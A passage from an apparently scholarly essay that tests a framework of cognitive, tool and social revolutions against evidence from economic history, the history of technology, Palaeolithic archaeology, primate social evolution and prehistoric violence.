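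Walther Hoffmann's older index of industrial output overstated growth for another reason. It covered only 56 per cent of industry, and Hoffmann scaled up the industries it covered to represent the whole. These included cotton and iron, which grew much faster than nearly everything else. The scaling effectively doubled their weight, as Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) point out in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*.

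From 1982 onwards Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley corrected these errors. The effect is clearest in total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that remains after one has accounted for additional machines and additional work. Economists commonly write output as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of profits in national income and A is total factor productivity. Nobody can observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as a remainder:

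growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Overestimating output growth by one percentage point therefore means overestimating productivity growth by one point too. Using Deane and Cole's output figures, Charles Feinstein put productivity growth at 1.3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830. Crafts and Harley lowered this to about 0.35 per cent. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data on output and hours of work and arrived at 0.19 per cent. After thirty years, the same capital and labour would have produced nearly 50 per cent more at Feinstein's rate, but about 6 per cent more at the newest rate. Crafts describes a slow acceleration with no take-off.

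The revised figures for the whole economy also show a gradual climb. The table gives growth in per cent a year, with the first column from Crafts and Harley and the others from Broadberry and van Leeuwen.

| Period | Output, Crafts and Harley | Output, newer estimate | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
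| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

Output grew faster and faster, but until 1830 most of the gain went into supporting more people. Britain's population would have taken more than two hundred years to double at its early eighteenth-century growth rate, but only about fifty at the rate of 1801–1830. By Childe's test, the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution are plainly revolutionary. Judged by income per head, they are not, because it grew more slowly between 1801 and 1830 than it had before 1760.

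The revision also changed estimates of the starting point. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* notes that estimates of the size of the British economy in the middle of the nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. If growth was slower but ended at the same level, Britain must already have been fairly rich when the factories came. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) places the decisive change around 1600, more than a century and a half before the factories. It finds no productivity growth in England before then, followed by steady growth of 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

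### Who still defends a break

Some historians think the revisers were wrong to look for the break in national averages. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that these averages hide changes in how and where people worked. More women and children were working for wages, whole regions specialised in a single trade, and industries such as glass, pottery and chemicals, which lack good output figures, were changing quickly. They also pointed out that when Crafts applied his method to a group of European countries, only Britain and Hungary showed a prolonged rise in the trend of industrial growth. Germany and Russia did not, although contemporaries saw both industrialise quickly. Berg and Hudson concluded that either the figures were poor or a country can be transformed without much change in its growth trend.

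Peter Temin used trade data to argue that Britain's technical progress extended beyond cotton and iron. Britain exported large amounts of pottery, silverware, soap and stationery, but if progress had been confined to cotton and iron, it should have concentrated on exporting those and imported its other manufactures. Crafts and Harley replied with a model of the whole economy in which farmland runs short while population grows quickly. Such a country has to pay for imported food, and it may export many kinds of goods even if most of its industries are improving slowly. The export figures are therefore compatible with both broad and narrow technical progress.

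The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Crafts and Harley agreed that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was unprecedented. New evidence later showed that Britain was already more industrial in the middle of the eighteenth century than Crafts and others had assumed in the 1980s, and in 2014 he conceded that industrial workers' productivity had therefore grown faster than they had believed. He still held that overall growth was gradual. The idea that national output leapt within a single generation no longer has much support. Berg and Hudson's case for a break in technique and in the organisation of work is stronger, but such a break came at a different time in each industry and region.

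### Phases that overlap

Other scholars have divided the history of technology without needing one moment of rupture. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), which P2P Foundation's *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology from Eotechnic to Paleotechnic* excerpts, the American critic Lewis Mumford split the previous thousand years into three phases, each with its own source of power and its own materials. The eotechnic phase, from about 1000 to 1750, ran on water and wood. Coal and iron characterised the paleotechnic phase, and electricity and alloys the neotechnic. (In later work he argued that symbols came before tools in human evolution.)

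Mumford insisted that the phases overlap. Water and wood technology peaked in Europe in the seventeenth century but matured in America only around 1850, when coal already dominated much of Britain. The great expansion of textile production in the eighteenth century began with water power, before steam engines drove the mills. Mumford concluded that modern industry would have emerged even if England had mined no coal. The historian E. A. Wrigley took nearly the opposite view in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). He argued that an economy that gets its heat and power from plants, animals, wind and water eventually runs out of land, and that coal removed this limit.

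Both can be partly right, since an economy may begin to industrialise on one source of power and need another to continue. Their disagreement also shows that the phases in a scheme depend on what it counts. Mumford built on the work of the biologist and town planner Patrick Geddes, who had recognised only the two later phases. Mumford added the eotechnic because he thought that people had made or foreshadowed all the key inventions before coal and iron took over. Romans were grinding corn with water-mills in the first century BC, and by the Domesday survey of 1086 England had about five thousand of them, or one for every four hundred people. A historian who dated the age of water power by widespread use rather than invention would start it a thousand years later.

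### Clusters and general-purpose technologies

The economist Carlota Perez uses the word "revolution" for clusters of inventions. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five since the eighteenth century and dates the start of each from a symbolic event: Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, the trial of the steam locomotive *Rocket* in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in Pittsburgh in 1875, the Ford Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. She counts a cluster as a revolution only if it spreads well beyond the industries where it began and changes common assumptions about how to run a business.

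Each of Perez's revolutions takes about half a century. In the first half, which she calls installation, investors pour money into the new industries until a financial bubble bursts. Governments and firms then adapt their rules and institutions, and in the second half, deployment, the technology reaches most of society. The invention, the boom and the broad benefit can therefore come decades apart. However, the pattern has only five instances, and some dates are flexible. Perez first took the crash of internet shares in 2000 as the turning point of the latest revolution, but after the financial crisis of 2008 she described the two crashes as a double bubble. Because the theory can accommodate a second crash in this way, it is of little help in predicting the date of the next one.

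Economists who study general-purpose technologies follow one technology at a time. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) defines a general-purpose technology as one that has much room for improvement at the start, eventually comes into wide use for many purposes, and makes other inventions and investments more valuable. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples.

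Such technologies tend to take a long time to raise productivity. Electric power excited people in the 1880s, but its main effect on American productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their factories around it. Steam took even longer. Engines in Britain supplied about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, and water power long remained cheaper for most users. Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830, and 0.24 points a year between 1830 and 1860, including railways. By comparison, computing and communications equipment added 0.61 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

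These estimates explain how famous inventions could coexist with slow growth. They also suggest that a general-purpose technology is hard to identify early, because the definition requires wide use and useful side-inventions, which take decades to appear. An observer in 1800 could have seen that the steam engine had room for improvement, but not that most of the economy would come to depend on it.

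### Technology in use

The British historian David Edgerton rejects dating history by inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that most histories of technology focus on what was new, and that a history of what people used would look different. For example, the German army, famous for its tanks, took some 600,000 horses when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Corrugated iron, a nineteenth-century material that few people would call revolutionary, roofed much of the poor world's growing cities in the twentieth century.

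Edgerton also distinguishes how widely people use a technology from how much difference it makes, which depends on what they would have used otherwise. Economic historians estimate this difference by calculating the "social saving". For railways, they take the cost of moving a ton of goods by canal, subtract the cost by rail, and multiply the result by the number of tons that went by rail. Crafts cites Gary Hawke's estimate that the railways of England and Wales saved £9.7 million in 1850, a little under 2 per cent of Britain's national output of £523 million. By another estimate, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without James Watt's improved steam engine.

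Measuring a technology's importance by how often people use it is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it works best for technologies that do an old job more cheaply. Some technologies matter because they make a new kind of act possible, and a few matter even though people hardly ever use them. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but they have shaped military planning ever since. For questions of security, how often people use a technology can be a poor measure of its effects.

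### What would count as evidence

These scholars would look for different evidence in the Britain of 1830. Childe would look for a bend in population growth, and would find it in the census. Smith would ask how far people's freedoms, obligations and rulers had changed, even if the change had taken a century. Crafts would calculate productivity, find that it had barely moved, and want to see a sustained acceleration across the whole economy before calling it a sudden break. Berg and Hudson would examine who was working in the textile districts, and how.

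To identify a technological revolution, Mumford would need to see a new combination of power and materials, and he would expect water-wheels to still be turning beside the steam engines. Perez would look for a cluster of technologies that had begun to change how unrelated businesses operated. She would see one revolution reaching maturity and a second, in steam and railways, just beginning. An economist looking for a general-purpose technology would check whether steam was leading to inventions outside the coal mines and cotton mills, and might have to wait another thirty years to find out. Edgerton would count the horses still in use and ask what the country would lose without the engines.

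This evidence doesn't show whether people faced new dangers. Population or productivity can rise steeply while people face the same thieves, armies and diseases, and new threats can appear without economic growth. To support the claim that each revolution brought new kinds of challenges, a historian would need cases like Childe's travelling smith, in which a new way of living or working exposed people to a harm that their old protections no longer prevented.

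## Did cognitive, tool and social revolutions happen, and in what order?

Zhang and colleagues do not date their three revolutions, so we have to check the order against the closest matches in archaeology. The cognitive revolution is the easiest to match. In *Sapiens*, a bestselling history of humankind, Harari (2014) dates a Cognitive Revolution to about 70,000 years ago, when our species began to form the elaborate structures he calls cultures. He dates an Agricultural Revolution to about 12,000 years ago and a Scientific Revolution to about 500 years ago.

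Harari's list includes no tool or social revolution, and his reason fits poorly with the HAE framework. He writes that humans had large brains, tools and complex social structures for two million years but remained weak, marginal animals, who often used their stone tools to crack open bones for the marrow. The best-known version of the Cognitive Revolution therefore comes long after tools and complex social structures. Harari credits our later success mainly to language.

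Psychologists use "cognitive revolution" to mean a change in how scientists study thought. In the 1950s George Miller, Noam Chomsky and others broke with behaviourism, which studied only what people and animals visibly did, and began to describe the mind as a system that processes information. This change is unrelated to the question of when people began to think as we do.

### The case for a sudden change

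Harari was popularising an older idea. From the 1970s, prehistorians wrote of an "Upper Palaeolithic Revolution", named after the last part of Europe's Old Stone Age. A Cambridge conference in the late 1980s, called "The Human Revolution", extended the idea to the whole species, as the archaeologist John Shea recounts in American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011). According to this model, people almost everywhere became behaviourally modern between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, meaning that they showed behaviours archaeologists took as signs of a mind like ours, such as making ornaments, pigments and complex tools and trading over long distances.

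Anyone who accepts the model has to explain a long delay, because people with bodies like ours existed long before the revolution it proposes. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* reports a minimum age of 233,000 ± 22,000 years for the oldest Homo sapiens fossils from that region.

The evidence for a break is strongest in Europe. Mellars (2002), in *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, lists twelve changes there, which radiocarbon dating places between about 43,000 and 35,000 years ago. People began to make long, regular stone blades and carefully shaped tools of bone, antler and ivory. They wore beads and pendants, and some of their shells came from several hundred kilometres away. They notched bones in patterns that may have been a way of counting, played flutes made from bird bones, and drew animals on the walls of the Chauvet cave in France. In some regions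 the number of inhabited sites also rose sharply.

However, most of these novelties reached Europe with a new population, *Homo sapiens* from Africa, who replaced the Neanderthals. An abrupt change in one region may show only when new people arrived. In Sydney, for example, iron and glass would appear abruptly in the archaeological record in 1788, when British settlers landed, but the settlers had not just undergone a mental leap. Mellars himself accepts that many of the same features appeared in Africa at least 20,000 to 30,000 years earlier, and seem to have emerged more gradually there.

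The American archaeologist Richard Klein nevertheless argued for a sudden change within Africa. In a 2000 paper, excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), he dated fully modern behaviour to 50,000 to 40,000 years ago and proposed that a genetic mutation had caused it. According to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), the mutation might have reorganised the brain, which had already reached its present size, and perhaps made modern speech possible. In a small population, its carriers could have had enough surviving children to spread it quickly.

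Klein based his case on a contrast between earlier and later inhabitants of the same South African caves. Those who camped there between 120,000 and 60,000 years ago made good stone tools, built fires and buried their dead. But they didn't fish, seldom hunted dangerous prey such as buffalo, and left no art that he considered indisputable. People who moved in about 20,000 years ago did all three. When critics pointed to older finds, such as barbed bone harpoons from the Congo that may be 90,000 years old, he questioned their dates or dismissed them as isolated masterpieces. He asked why people capable of such work had left so little of it.

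The question is fair, but the mutation is only one possible answer. Klein admitted that nobody could test the hypothesis at the time, because fossils don't preserve speech or the fine structure of the brain. As support, he cited a newly discovered gene, FOXP2, because people with a damaged copy have trouble understanding language. Shea notes that geneticists later found the supposedly crucial variant of FOXP2 in Neanderthals too. This removed the best-known candidate for the mutation, but there could have been another. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the more general problem that genetic changes may have resulted from cultural innovation rather than caused it.

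Tattersall (2019), in *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, suggests that the brain became ready for language when our skeleton took its present form, about 200,000 years ago, but that people did not use this potential for another 100,000 years. In his account, somebody then began to attach meanings to particular sounds, and language and symbolic thought developed together. This explanation does not require a late mutation. Tattersall compares the delay to the evolution of birds, whose ancestors had feathers long before they flew.

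As evidence of a cognitive revolution, Tattersall cites pigment mixed from ochre about 100,000 years ago, pierced shells, and engraved plaques about 80,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa. He argues that before then, people would invent something and then change very little for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas afterwards they kept inventing. He sets aside older symbolic-looking objects, such as a shell with a zigzag engraving from about 500,000 years ago, because they are isolated. Excluding them is reasonable if one wants evidence of a shared custom, but it makes the beginning look more abrupt than it may have been. Even by his own account, the revolution took a few tens of thousands of years, several times as long as cities have existed.

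### Early and scattered evidence from Africa

McBrearty and Brooks (2000) made the best-known case against the human revolution in *The revolution that wasn't*, published the same year as Klein's paper. They argued that scholars had treated Europe as the standard and underestimated how much evidence Africa held. They cited blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, fishing, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration at African sites tens of thousands of years older than the supposed revolution. This evidence came from sites far apart in place and time, which suggested that Africans had developed these technologies and behaviours gradually and later carried them to other continents.

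This contradicts the human revolution because the components are too old and did not arrive as a set. But gradual assembly still implies progress towards a finished package, which later archaeologists have also questioned. Shea looked for five basic ways of working stone at eastern African sites from between 284,000 and 6,000 years ago. He found that toolmakers took up some methods, dropped them and took them up again, probably as their needs changed, with neither a revolution nor a steady accumulation.

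Shea also points out that archaeologists can easily underestimate the intelligence of people who made simple tools. Some people today knock rough edges onto river pebbles when they need to cut something, and the results can be indistinguishable from tools made two million years ago by hominins (members of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees).

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and reached a similar conclusion. They found neither a point at which the full set of modern behaviours appeared nor a gradual accumulation across the continent. Innovations started at different times in different regions and lasted for different periods, and little changed for long stretches. Scerri and Will think these populations had similar mental abilities but expressed them differently for several reasons, especially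 differences in their size, structure and connections.

Population could have this effect by helping skills survive and improve. If only two people in an isolated band know how to make a certain glue, the band can lose the skill when both die in a bad winter. If the band regularly meets ten others, somebody elsewhere will probably still know the recipe and may have improved it. On Scerri and Will's account, our species took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which improvements reliably built on one another.

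Stone tools from Sibudu, a rock shelter in South Africa, show how an innovation could fade. Between roughly 65,000 and 60,000 years ago, people there made tools in a style called the Howiesons Poort. It included small blades with one blunted edge, which often feature in arguments about early modern behaviour. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* (Will and Conard, 2020) reports an analysis of thousands of stone pieces from eight successive layers. The share of blades and blunted pieces fell from older to younger layers, and the pieces became smaller. The change at Sibudu coincided with a shift towards larger prey and more open vegetation, and seven other sites did not all follow the same course. A sudden improvement in the brain would not explain why people gradually gave up the tools cited as evidence of it.

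There was a late surge in symbolic objects, however, after 45,000 years ago. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) discusses a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether the surge merely reflects the better survival of younger objects and concluded that it was real. But Colagè and d'Errico also cite research by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, whose minds are as modern as anyone's and who may leave almost no lasting symbolic objects. The number of beads found is therefore a better measure of how often people made durable beads than of whether they could think symbolically.

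On this evidence, a cognitive revolution 70,000 or 45,000 years ago looks doubtful. People seem to have become more inventive, more numerous or better connected at various times, and in some regions the results were dramatic. There is much less evidence that their minds suddenly improved.

### The first stone tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in northern Kenya, and are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers struck sharp flakes more than 10 centimetres long and probably also used stones for pounding, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026). Some archaeologists have questioned whether the tools belong to the dated layer. Even if they don't, hominins were making tools at Nyayanga, also in Kenya, between 2.9 and 2.6 million years ago. Those tools are Oldowan, a style made by striking flakes off a stone core with another stone.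 Teeth found at Nyayanga belong to *Paranthropus*, a relative of ours with huge jaws that was not our ancestor, so more than one kind of hominin may have made tools.

Most early sites have tools from a single moment, but Namorotukunan in Kenya's Turkana Basin has three layers of them. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) dates the layers to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed direction many times, and sediments can preserve the direction it had when they settled. The team matched the alternating directions in Namorotukunan's sediments to the known dates of the reversals, using as reference points a volcanic ash 3.44 million years old at the bottom and, near the top, the traces of a lake that spread about 2.2 million years ago.

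For about 300,000 years, toolmakers in the region kept selecting certain kinds of rock and making sharp flakes in much the same way, even as the climate grew drier and more variable. Cut marks on animal bones show that they used the tools for butchery. If this was a revolution, the technology it introduced then stayed almost the same for ten thousand generations or more.

Did hominins ever forget how to make tools? Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for breaks among 91 dated Oldowan sites in Africa. They found four gaps, of about 90,000 to 180,000 years, and examined each with a "surprise test". The test compares the site on one side of a gap with the *k* nearest sites in time on the other side, and asks whether it lies further away than their spacing would lead one to expect. It expresses the answer as a number *S* between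 0 and 1, which is higher the more the gap stands out. If the same process produced all the sites, the probability of getting a value at least as high as *S* is

P = (1 − S)^(k−1)

By convention, a result counts as surprising if *P* is below 0.05. That requires *S* to exceed about 0.53 with five comparison sites, or about 0.28 with ten. Key and colleagues ran the test with both five and ten sites. Because the dates are uncertain, they also repeated the test 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from each site's possible range. The lowest *P* they obtained was about 0.07, so none of the gaps counted as surprising.

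Key and colleagues combine this result with earlier studies of Lomekwi and of later tools to infer that toolmaking continued without a break from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The test can't establish this, because failing to detect a break doesn't show that there was none, and with only five comparison sites, a gap has to be very large to stand out. They also acknowledge that hominins could have repeatedly forgotten and reinvented toolmaking, since this too could leave sites without unusual gaps between them.

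Key used another method, optimal linear estimation, to estimate when toolmaking began. Biologists use it to date extinctions. The last confirmed sighting of a dodo was in 1662, but the species probably survived a little longer, and the spacing of the last few sightings suggests how much longer. Archaeologists apply the same reasoning in reverse to the oldest known sites. The estimate is a weighted sum of their dates,

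T = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₖtₖ,

where the weights add up to one and come from a statistical theory of extreme values. If the oldest sites lie close together in time, the estimated beginning is only a little earlier than the oldest of them. If they lie far apart, it is much earlier.

Using only Oldowan sites, Key estimates that stone toolmaking began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Adding Lomekwi moves the estimate to 3.89 million. Key reports it to the exact year, 3,887,525 years ago, but warns that the dates behind it are far less precise. Because a single site moved the estimate by about 450,000 years or more, it is better read as a reason to expect older tools than as a date for the first one.

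### When did toolmaking depend on teaching?

A "tool revolution" could mean the time when people came to depend on techniques that no one could have invented alone, rather than the time when the first stone flake was made. Such techniques come from cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last. Researchers' estimates of when cumulative culture began differ by about two million years.

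Some archaeologists argue that even Oldowan tools required cultural transmission, because people in experiments learn to make them better with instruction. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, objected that this shows only that instruction helps. To test whether people need it, they left 28 volunteers alone, one at a time, for up to four hours, without telling them to make a tool. Each volunteer had a block of granite, a river cobble, a half-sphere of glass that would break like flint, and a box with a reward inside, held shut by a rope.

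Twenty-five of the volunteers knew nothing about how to make stone tools. All 25 tried at least one of the early techniques, and 22 made a cutting tool and used it without further help. Across the whole group, people took 36 minutes on average to make their first sharp edge, and most first tried other things, such as pounding the rope or untwisting its fibres.

The experiment is good evidence that people today can reinvent the technique without a teacher, but weaker evidence about hominins, who had smaller brains and differently shaped hands. Most of the volunteers had also seen stone tools, even if they had not seen anyone make one, so they knew that stone could cut. The experiment shows that an Oldowan flake does not prove that its maker had a teacher, though the maker may have had one.

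Later technology is harder to explain without teaching. Hand-axes, which toolmakers shaped on both sides, date from about 1.75 million years ago and take much longer to master than earlier tools. Key thinks language may even have been a prerequisite for them. But he also cites an analysis by Paige and Perreault that finds clear signs of cumulative culture only from about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar period, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. One of its examples is the stone-tipped spear, whose maker had to prepare several parts and join them, often with an adhesive. This would be extremely difficult to learn only by watching.

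Colagè and d'Errico asked what kind of teaching was needed to pass on each of 103 Palaeolithic cultural traits. They concluded that people could explain things openly to one another, perhaps with both words and gestures, by at least 600,000 years ago. They consider the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago crucial for modern language. These conclusions depend on modern researchers' judgments of what was hard to learn, and Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that their own upbringing may bias those judgments. Still, even the later date for cumulative culture is about half a million years before Harari's Cognitive Revolution.

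### What would a social revolution be?

"Social" could refer to at least three developments: life in groups, cooperation among stranger, and cities. Group living is the oldest by far. A larger proportion of species live in stable groups among primates than in any other order of mammals, according to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. The evolutionary biologists Susanne Shultz, Christopher Opie and Quentin Atkinson estimated in 2011, from the family tree of living primates, that such groups first appeared about 52 million years ago. Group living protects animals from predators, but they have to compete for food, manage rivals and agree on where to go and when to rest.

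According to the social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar made famous in the 1990s, these demands helped to produce large brains. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends a strict version, in which animals solve a problem in their environment, such as predators, by living in a close-knit group, and need large brains to hold the group together. The main evidence is that primates with larger groups tend to have larger brains, especially a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

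Critics doubt how general this pattern is and what causes it. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* argues that it does not hold for African mole-rats, some of which live in highly organised colonies. It also reports that social ground squirrels have larger brains only because they have larger bodies, and that newer analyses with more primate species challenge the original finding. Diet is a rival explanation, since an animal may need a good memory to find ripe fruit. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found that both matter. If the hypothesis is even partly right, social life came before advanced thought and helped to cause it, which is the opposite of the HAE order.

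Cooperation among strangers is much harder to date, because a bargain or a shared meal leaves little physical evidence. Archaeologists mostly rely on how far materials travelled. In 2018 Alison Brooks and colleagues reported that roughly 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from sources up to about 95 kilometres away. They may have traded for it with people they hardly knew, or fetched it themselves. The shells that moved several hundred kilometres across Europe after 43,000 years ago are stronger evidence of exchange, but they too could have passed between neighbours who knew each other well.

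Cities are the most recent candidate for a social revolution and the easiest to recognise. Childe's Urban Revolution began about 5,000 years ago and brought large numbers of unrelated people under common rulers. Of the candidates, it most closely resembles the HAE framework's Society, since both have specialised roles and lines of command. But it does not mark when humans became social, because they had always lived in organised groups.

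In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the idea that societies climb through fixed stages, from small equal bands to tribes, chiefdoms and states. They argue that people have often moved between kinds of society deliberately, sometimes within a single year. On the Great Plains of North America, the Cheyenne and Lakota gathered in summer for the buffalo hunt and appointed police who could punish anyone who endangered it. After the season they split into small bands, and the police force, which the standard scheme treats as a feature of states, lost its powers.

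Graeber and Wengrow also discuss settlements in Ukraine from about 6,000 years ago, where thousands of houses stood in large rings with no clear signs of a ruling class. Archaeologists disagree about how many people lived there and whether they stayed all year, so these settlements are less secure examples than the Plains. The historian Walter Scheidel has objected that the book underrates material conditions, and that farming and population growth pushed many societies towards states in the long run. The two positions are partly compatible, because states can become more common over thousands of years even if no society has to pass through a fixed set of stages.

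### The two orders compared

The table lists the main candidates from oldest to youngest, with the HAE level each most resembles. Several of the dates are estimates, and archaeologists may find older tools or ornaments.

| Development | Years ago | Closest HAE level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable groups of primates | about 52 million | Society | Estimate from the family tree of living species |
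| Flaked stone tools | 3.3 million, perhaps 3.9 million | Doer | Lomekwi finds; estimate by Key |
| Lasting toolmaking tradition at one site | 2.75 to 2.44 million | Doer | Braun and colleagues |
| Clear cumulative culture | about 600,000, disputed | All three | Paige and Perreault, as cited by Key |
| Stone from distant sources | about 300,000 | Society, if people traded for it | Obsidian at Olorgesailie |
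| Symbolic leap | about 100,000 | Thinker | Tattersall |
| Cognitive Revolution | about 70,000 | Thinker | Harari |
| "Human revolution" | 50,000 to 40,000 | Thinker | Klein; the model that McBrearty and Brooks reject |
| First cities | about 5,000 | Society | Childe |

The HAE order is thought, tools, society. If society means group living, the archaeological order is the reverse: society, tools, thought. If it means cities, society does come last, but tools still come before thought. Flaked tools are more than three million years older than any of the proposed cognitive revolutions, and no plausible correction of the dates could close that gap. If McBrearty and Brooks or Scerri and Will are right, there was no single cognitive revolution to place in the sequence.

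### Must thought come before tools?

Zhang and colleagues could reply that this takes "cognitive revolution" too literally. They would be right that some thought must have come first, because nobody makes a tool without some idea of what it is for. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees* notes that the only hominins known from the time of Lomekwi had brains no larger than those of living African apes, and that our common ancestor with chimpanzees probably already used unmodified stones. Even an ape that picks out a good stone and carries it to a nut tree is planning ahead.

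But the reply puts thought before made tools only by relying on a kind of thinking that apes and humans share, so this thinking cannot be a cognitive revolution in the sense of a human transition that brought new challenges. The reply also does not support the full order of cognitive, tool and social revolutions, because the apes and early hominins who thought this way already lived in groups. Thought and society together would come first, followed by made tools.

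Lewis Mumford made a more ambitious case that the mind came first. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) he argued that scholars had overemphasised "man the tool-maker". Many animals build and use things, and early stone tools were hardly more impressive than a beaver's dam or a bird's nest. He thought humans stood apart because they first worked on themselves, through dreams, ritual, gesture and language, and only later improved their equipment. Tools seem primary to us because the songs and dances of the period did not survive as its stone did.

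Mumford was right about the bias, because archaeologists can learn almost nothing from a stone flake about what its maker said or sang. But missing evidence cannot show that ritual came first, or even that it existed. His argument is also more about importance than about dates. Symbols could have mattered more than tools in making us human even if they appeared three million years later.

Key describes a third possibility, in which bodies, minds, tools and social learning changed one another over millions of years. For example, hominins who cut and pound their food can eat a richer diet with less chewing. A richer diet allows a smaller gut, which leaves more energy for the brain, which uses about a quarter of a resting person's energy. A larger brain helps hominins find better food and make better tools. Each improvement also makes learning from others more worthwhile, so skilled teachers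 and attentive pupils have an advantage.

Some of this has experimental support. In one study that Key cites, people who trained to make stone tools showed changes in the connections between brain areas, and people with certain brain features were better at making hand-axes. Other studies found that making hand-axes engages areas involved in language. These experiments show that toolmaking could have shaped the brain, but not that it did. Key presents several of his proposed loops as conjecture, and he often cannot tell which part changed first. For example, a small projection on a bone in the palm steadies the hand during heavy work with stone. The oldest example is 1.42 million years old. The projection may have made hand-axes possible, or it may have evolved because people were already using them.

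Co-evolution fits the dates best of the three views. It explains why simple tools could come so long before large brains and ornaments, and why better tools, larger brains and more demanding kinds of teaching then tended to appear together. It also rules out a fixed sequence from thinking to acting to living in groups, because each was both a cause and an effect of the others. Human prehistory therefore does not support the HAE framework's first principle, that autonomy follows one pathway. Support for that principle has to come from how engineers build agents.

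## Did technology determine what happened to human security?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that each revolution in human history brought new kinds of challenges, which could be true whatever order the revolutions came in. Violence is a good challenge to check first because blows to the head and arrow wounds leave marks on bone, which archaeologists can count even from long before written records.

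### Violence before farming

People injured one another before our species existed. About 430,000 years ago, at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, somebody struck another person twice on the forehead with the same object, according to *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation*. Evidence of war is harder to find, since a broken skull doesn't show whether two groups were fighting or just two people.

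The best-known early evidence of repeated attacks comes from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan's Nile Valley where hunter-gatherers buried their dead at least 13,400 years ago. In *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021) re-examined 61 skeletons and found injuries on 41, with men and women about equally affected. A child of about four had projectile wounds in the skull and thigh. About a quarter of the people with wounds had both healed and unhealed ones, so they had survived one attack and died around the time of another. This counts against the view of some earlier researchers that the cemetery resulted from a single battle. Crevecoeur and colleagues think that sharp changes in climate probably set off the raids.

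Researchers disagree about how old war is. In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) defines war as members of one group banding together to kill members of another, which requires neither armies nor fortresses. He argues that war, by this definition, is older than farming and settled life. In *War Before History*, Ferguson (2008) argues that the evidence of war appears after earlier periods without war, but says most archaeologists hold a view somewhere in between.

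Both sides also use descriptions of recent foragers, but a dispute about one dataset shows that the conclusions depend heavily on how deaths are counted. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg collected 148 killings from accounts of 21 mobile foraging societies. Only about a third were killings between groups, and they concluded that such societies are not particularly warlike. Glowacki reread the same accounts and found that Fry and Söderberg had recorded zero war deaths wherever the writer described war but gave no number of dead. They recorded zero for the Yukaghir of Siberia, for example, although the source describes villages posting guards against raids and attackers killing warriors in their sleep.

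That serious flaw removes much of the support for the claim that foragers were peaceful, but it doesn't show how often people fought 50,000 years ago. Glowacki himself warns that foragers who live among powerful farming neighbours are a poor guide to how our ancestors lived, and he was still arguing with Fry a year later in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war* (2025). War before farming seems likely in some places, but nobody knows how common it was.

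### Violence after farming and cities

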